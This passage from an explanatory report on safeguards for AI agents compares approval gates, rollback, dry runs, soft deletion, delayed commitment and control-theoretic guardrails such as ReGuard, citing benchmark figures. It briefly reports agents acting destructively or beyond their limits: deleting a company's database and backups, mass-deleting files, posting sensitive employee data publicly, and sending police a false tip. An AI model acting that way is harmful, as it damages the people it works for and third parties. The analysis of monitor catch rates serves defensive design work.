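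Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo may not reduce the number of prompts. In a replay of 1,209 harmless runs, Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing. Some of the gate's prompts arose because it also treated many web requests as possible leaks.

### When undo is enough

Undoing an action can replace checking it in advance only if there is a way to undo it that the agent cannot destroy, somebody notices the harm in time, and nobody has yet acted on the result.

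To meet the first condition, someone must save the old state before the action, and the operator must have permission to restore it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps so that a person can inspect them before approving the action.

PocketOS's own backups did not meet the second condition, because the command that deleted the volume also deleted them. Railway's copy at another site survived because the agent's token did not give access to it.

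Time is often the hardest condition to meet. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip only after 81 days. People may also build on a mistake before it is undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and then a colleague edited the same file. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A merging procedure removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the two had changed separate paragraphs. Where they had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

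The last condition fails when information reaches other people. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public Slack channel. The agent deletes the message, checks who has access to the file and tells the people concerned. This may stop the data from spreading further, but anyone who has read it still knows it.

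That example comes from a benchmark of 50 repair tasks. For each task, Li and colleagues had an agent draft ten recovery plans and used a small model trained on human preferences to choose one. They estimate that people would prefer the resulting repair to the unaided agent's 67% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often either repair succeeded. The benchmark also assumes that someone has already detected the harm. Li and colleagues present recovery as a supplement to prevention.

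### How often rollback works

Few studies measure how often recovery succeeds. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory and stored state, identifies 27 that deal with recovery and finds that none reports a success rate.

Some of the best evidence that undo is useful comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, who built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. STRATUS handles each attempted repair as a transaction, a group of steps that it either keeps or reverses as a whole:

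1. It records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score has not risen, it keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them in reverse order and can try another repair.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems (69%) when it could undo failed repairs and retry. It solved only three when it could retry but not undo, and two with a single attempt. Failed repairs apparently left the system harder to fix. The sample is small. The full method took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt.

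These rates measure successful repair, not successful undo. Chen and colleagues assume that undo restores the earlier state exactly, but acknowledge that this is hard to achieve for every change. The severity score can also miss harm. For example, STRATUS would keep a repair that deleted customer records without triggering an alert.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler system with a similar gap. The system copies the project folder before a risky command and restores the copy if the command returns an error. It recovered from all 20 failures in a small test, but it would not undo a command that deleted the wrong folder without returning an error. Copying a 250-megabyte project added 1.8 seconds to an operation that normally took 4.7 seconds.

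Restoring local files can be fast. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median of about four milliseconds over 15 trials. Undoing actions on remote services is harder, partly because the agent may not know whether its action took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated services that carried out a request but whose confirmation never arrived. Two small models completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying the request duplicated an effect, such as charging a customer twice, in 53% of trials.

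Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in only about 21% of such cases with simple retries. The rate rose to 97% when every service recognised and ignored repeated requests, so the design of the service mattered far more than the choice of model. These tests measured recovery from faults, but the confirmation of a command that undoes a harmful action can be lost in the same way.

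Rolling back the agent itself can also cause it to repeat actions. An agent that returns to an earlier point in its run may resend an email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that systems need to record which effects have reached the outside world.

### Dry runs, soft deletion and delayed commitment

Operators can make some actions easier to reverse, or put off the moment when they become final.

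In a dry run, a service reports what a command would do without running it. Patil and colleagues suggest showing this preview to the user, who, instead of reading a deletion command, could read a list of the files it would delete. STRATUS uses dry runs to find errors before it changes a cloud system. However, a system may change between the preview and the real command, and a preview can't show how an email's recipient will react.

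Soft deletion hides or moves data instead of erasing it. When an agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume. It rejects destructive actions that it cannot make recoverable. Soft-deleted data still takes up storage, and the method is unsuitable when someone needs the data gone, for example because it contains a customer's medical history.

Delayed commitment holds an action back until the related steps have succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. Atomix sends the email once every step has succeeded and any earlier work on the same bookings has finished. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards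 the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested several methods on 500 emails that should not have gone out:

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restarting from a saved point | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified as reversible | 300 |
| Cancelling or compensating afterwards | 400 |

Every method also sent all 500 valid emails. Atomix's result depends on someone classifying each tool correctly and on every action going through Atomix. In a separate test on 30 customer-service tasks with frequent faults, Atomix completed 17 cleanly and restarting from a saved point completed 16. None of the other methods, including compensating afterwards, completed more than two.

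A delay prevents harm only if something reveals the problem before the action becomes final. Atomix would still send an email with the wrong price if all the bookings succeeded, unless the operator added a check of the email's contents.

### Checks that wait and checks that run alongside

A check can make the agent wait for a decision, or it can run while the agent continues. If each check takes two seconds, waiting adds almost 17 minutes to a run of 500 actions.

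A parallel check avoids this delay, but the action may finish before the check does. Claude Code deleted 48,000 files at a speed that would remove more than 800 in two seconds. Losing them may be acceptable if they are easy to restore. A parallel check would probably not have saved the PocketOS database, because a single request deleted it.

Operators can let reversible actions run while they are being checked and make the agent wait for the check before irreversible ones. *Parallax* (2026) similarly recommends saving the old state before destructive local actions and requiring human approval for irreversible external ones.

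Delayed commitment allows a compromise in which the agent keeps working while an action is held. For example, a slow check could examine an email while it is in Atomix's queue. As with edit automata, this fails if the agent needs the result of the held action.

### How much a check is worth

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of $500,000, and a check catches 89% of dangerous actions, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's study. The expected loss that the check prevents is

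1/10,000 × $500,000 × 0.89 = $44.50.

Checking an action is therefore worthwhile if it costs no more than $44.50, including delays and false alarms. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and each error costs $20 of someone's time, false alarms add only about 20 cents per action.

A check is worth less when there is a good way to undo the action. If a backup reduces the loss to $5,000, the check is worth only about 45 cents. At $60 an hour, a person would have to finish the review in less than half a minute for it to be worthwhile, but an automated rule could still cost much less than it saves.

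This assumes that the backup always works. If it fails one time in ten, the average loss from a dangerous action is

0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $54,500,

and the check is worth about $4.85. The occasional failure of the backup makes the check almost 11 times as valuable, so an operator who relies on undo should test it regularly.

The chance of a disaster is usually the least certain number. If it is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the check in the first example is worth 45 cents instead of $44.50. The catch rate matters much less. At 83%, the classifier's catch rate on real overeager actions in March, the check would still be worth $41.50. A small company that could not survive a $500,000 loss should be willing to pay more than these averages.

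### When blocking does harm

So far, blocking an action has only caused delays or lost money, but it can also be dangerous. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and a check blocks its next command, the car may crash because nobody is steering. Blocking every repair during a cloud outage leaves customers without the service.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues use control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, to build ReGuard, a guardrail that can replace an AI agent's proposed action with a safer one. A monitor predicts whether the proposed action will make a later failure unavoidable. A switching rule runs the action if the monitor accepts it, and otherwise runs a safer action chosen by a fallback policy.

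The prediction is based on a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which falls below zero in a crash. For any situation *z*, the safety value is

*V*(*z*) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>t</sub> *margin*<sub>t</sub>,

where π is a way of choosing actions and *t* is a moment in the future. For each way of acting, the formula takes the smallest margin that the car would ever have, and then it picks the way of acting that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. If even the best result is negative, the car can no longer avoid a crash.

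Suppose a car is 10 metres from an obstacle. If it steers away now, its margins over the next few steps might be 6, 3, 4 and 8 metres. The smallest is 3, so the car is safe. If it continues straight for one more step, it will still be 5 metres away, but even the sharpest turn might then give margins of 1 and −1. A check that considers only the next step would allow the car to go straight, while ReGuard's monitor should reject that action.

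Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, with one billion parameters, to estimate these values from text descriptions of a simulated road. It learned by trial and error from what happened to the car. They then compared its driving with that of other guardrails:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
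| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Comparison system with exact knowledge of the road | 85.2% | 13.2% |

They also used ReGuard to protect three other models, taking over only when its monitor predicted danger. It produced the highest success rate with each. A guardrail that only stopped the car had fewer failures, but only because the simulation ended when it stopped, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a separate recovery policy to that guardrail helped little, because the guardrail's monitor considered only the next step and often warned too late.

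In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o, while the unprotected Llama models succeeded with four or five. In another test, ReGuard could only advise a driver simulated by a language model. The share of safe trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent warnings.

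ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the driving actions from which the fallback policy could not save the car, so it overestimated the policy's ability to recover. ReGuard is also trained for one fixed definition of failure, and it needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action. Such a simulator is much harder to build for a company's computer network than for a car on a flat road. Pausing is also safer for most office software than for a moving car, so an operator of office software may gain more from a reliable way to stop the agent than from a learned recovery policy.
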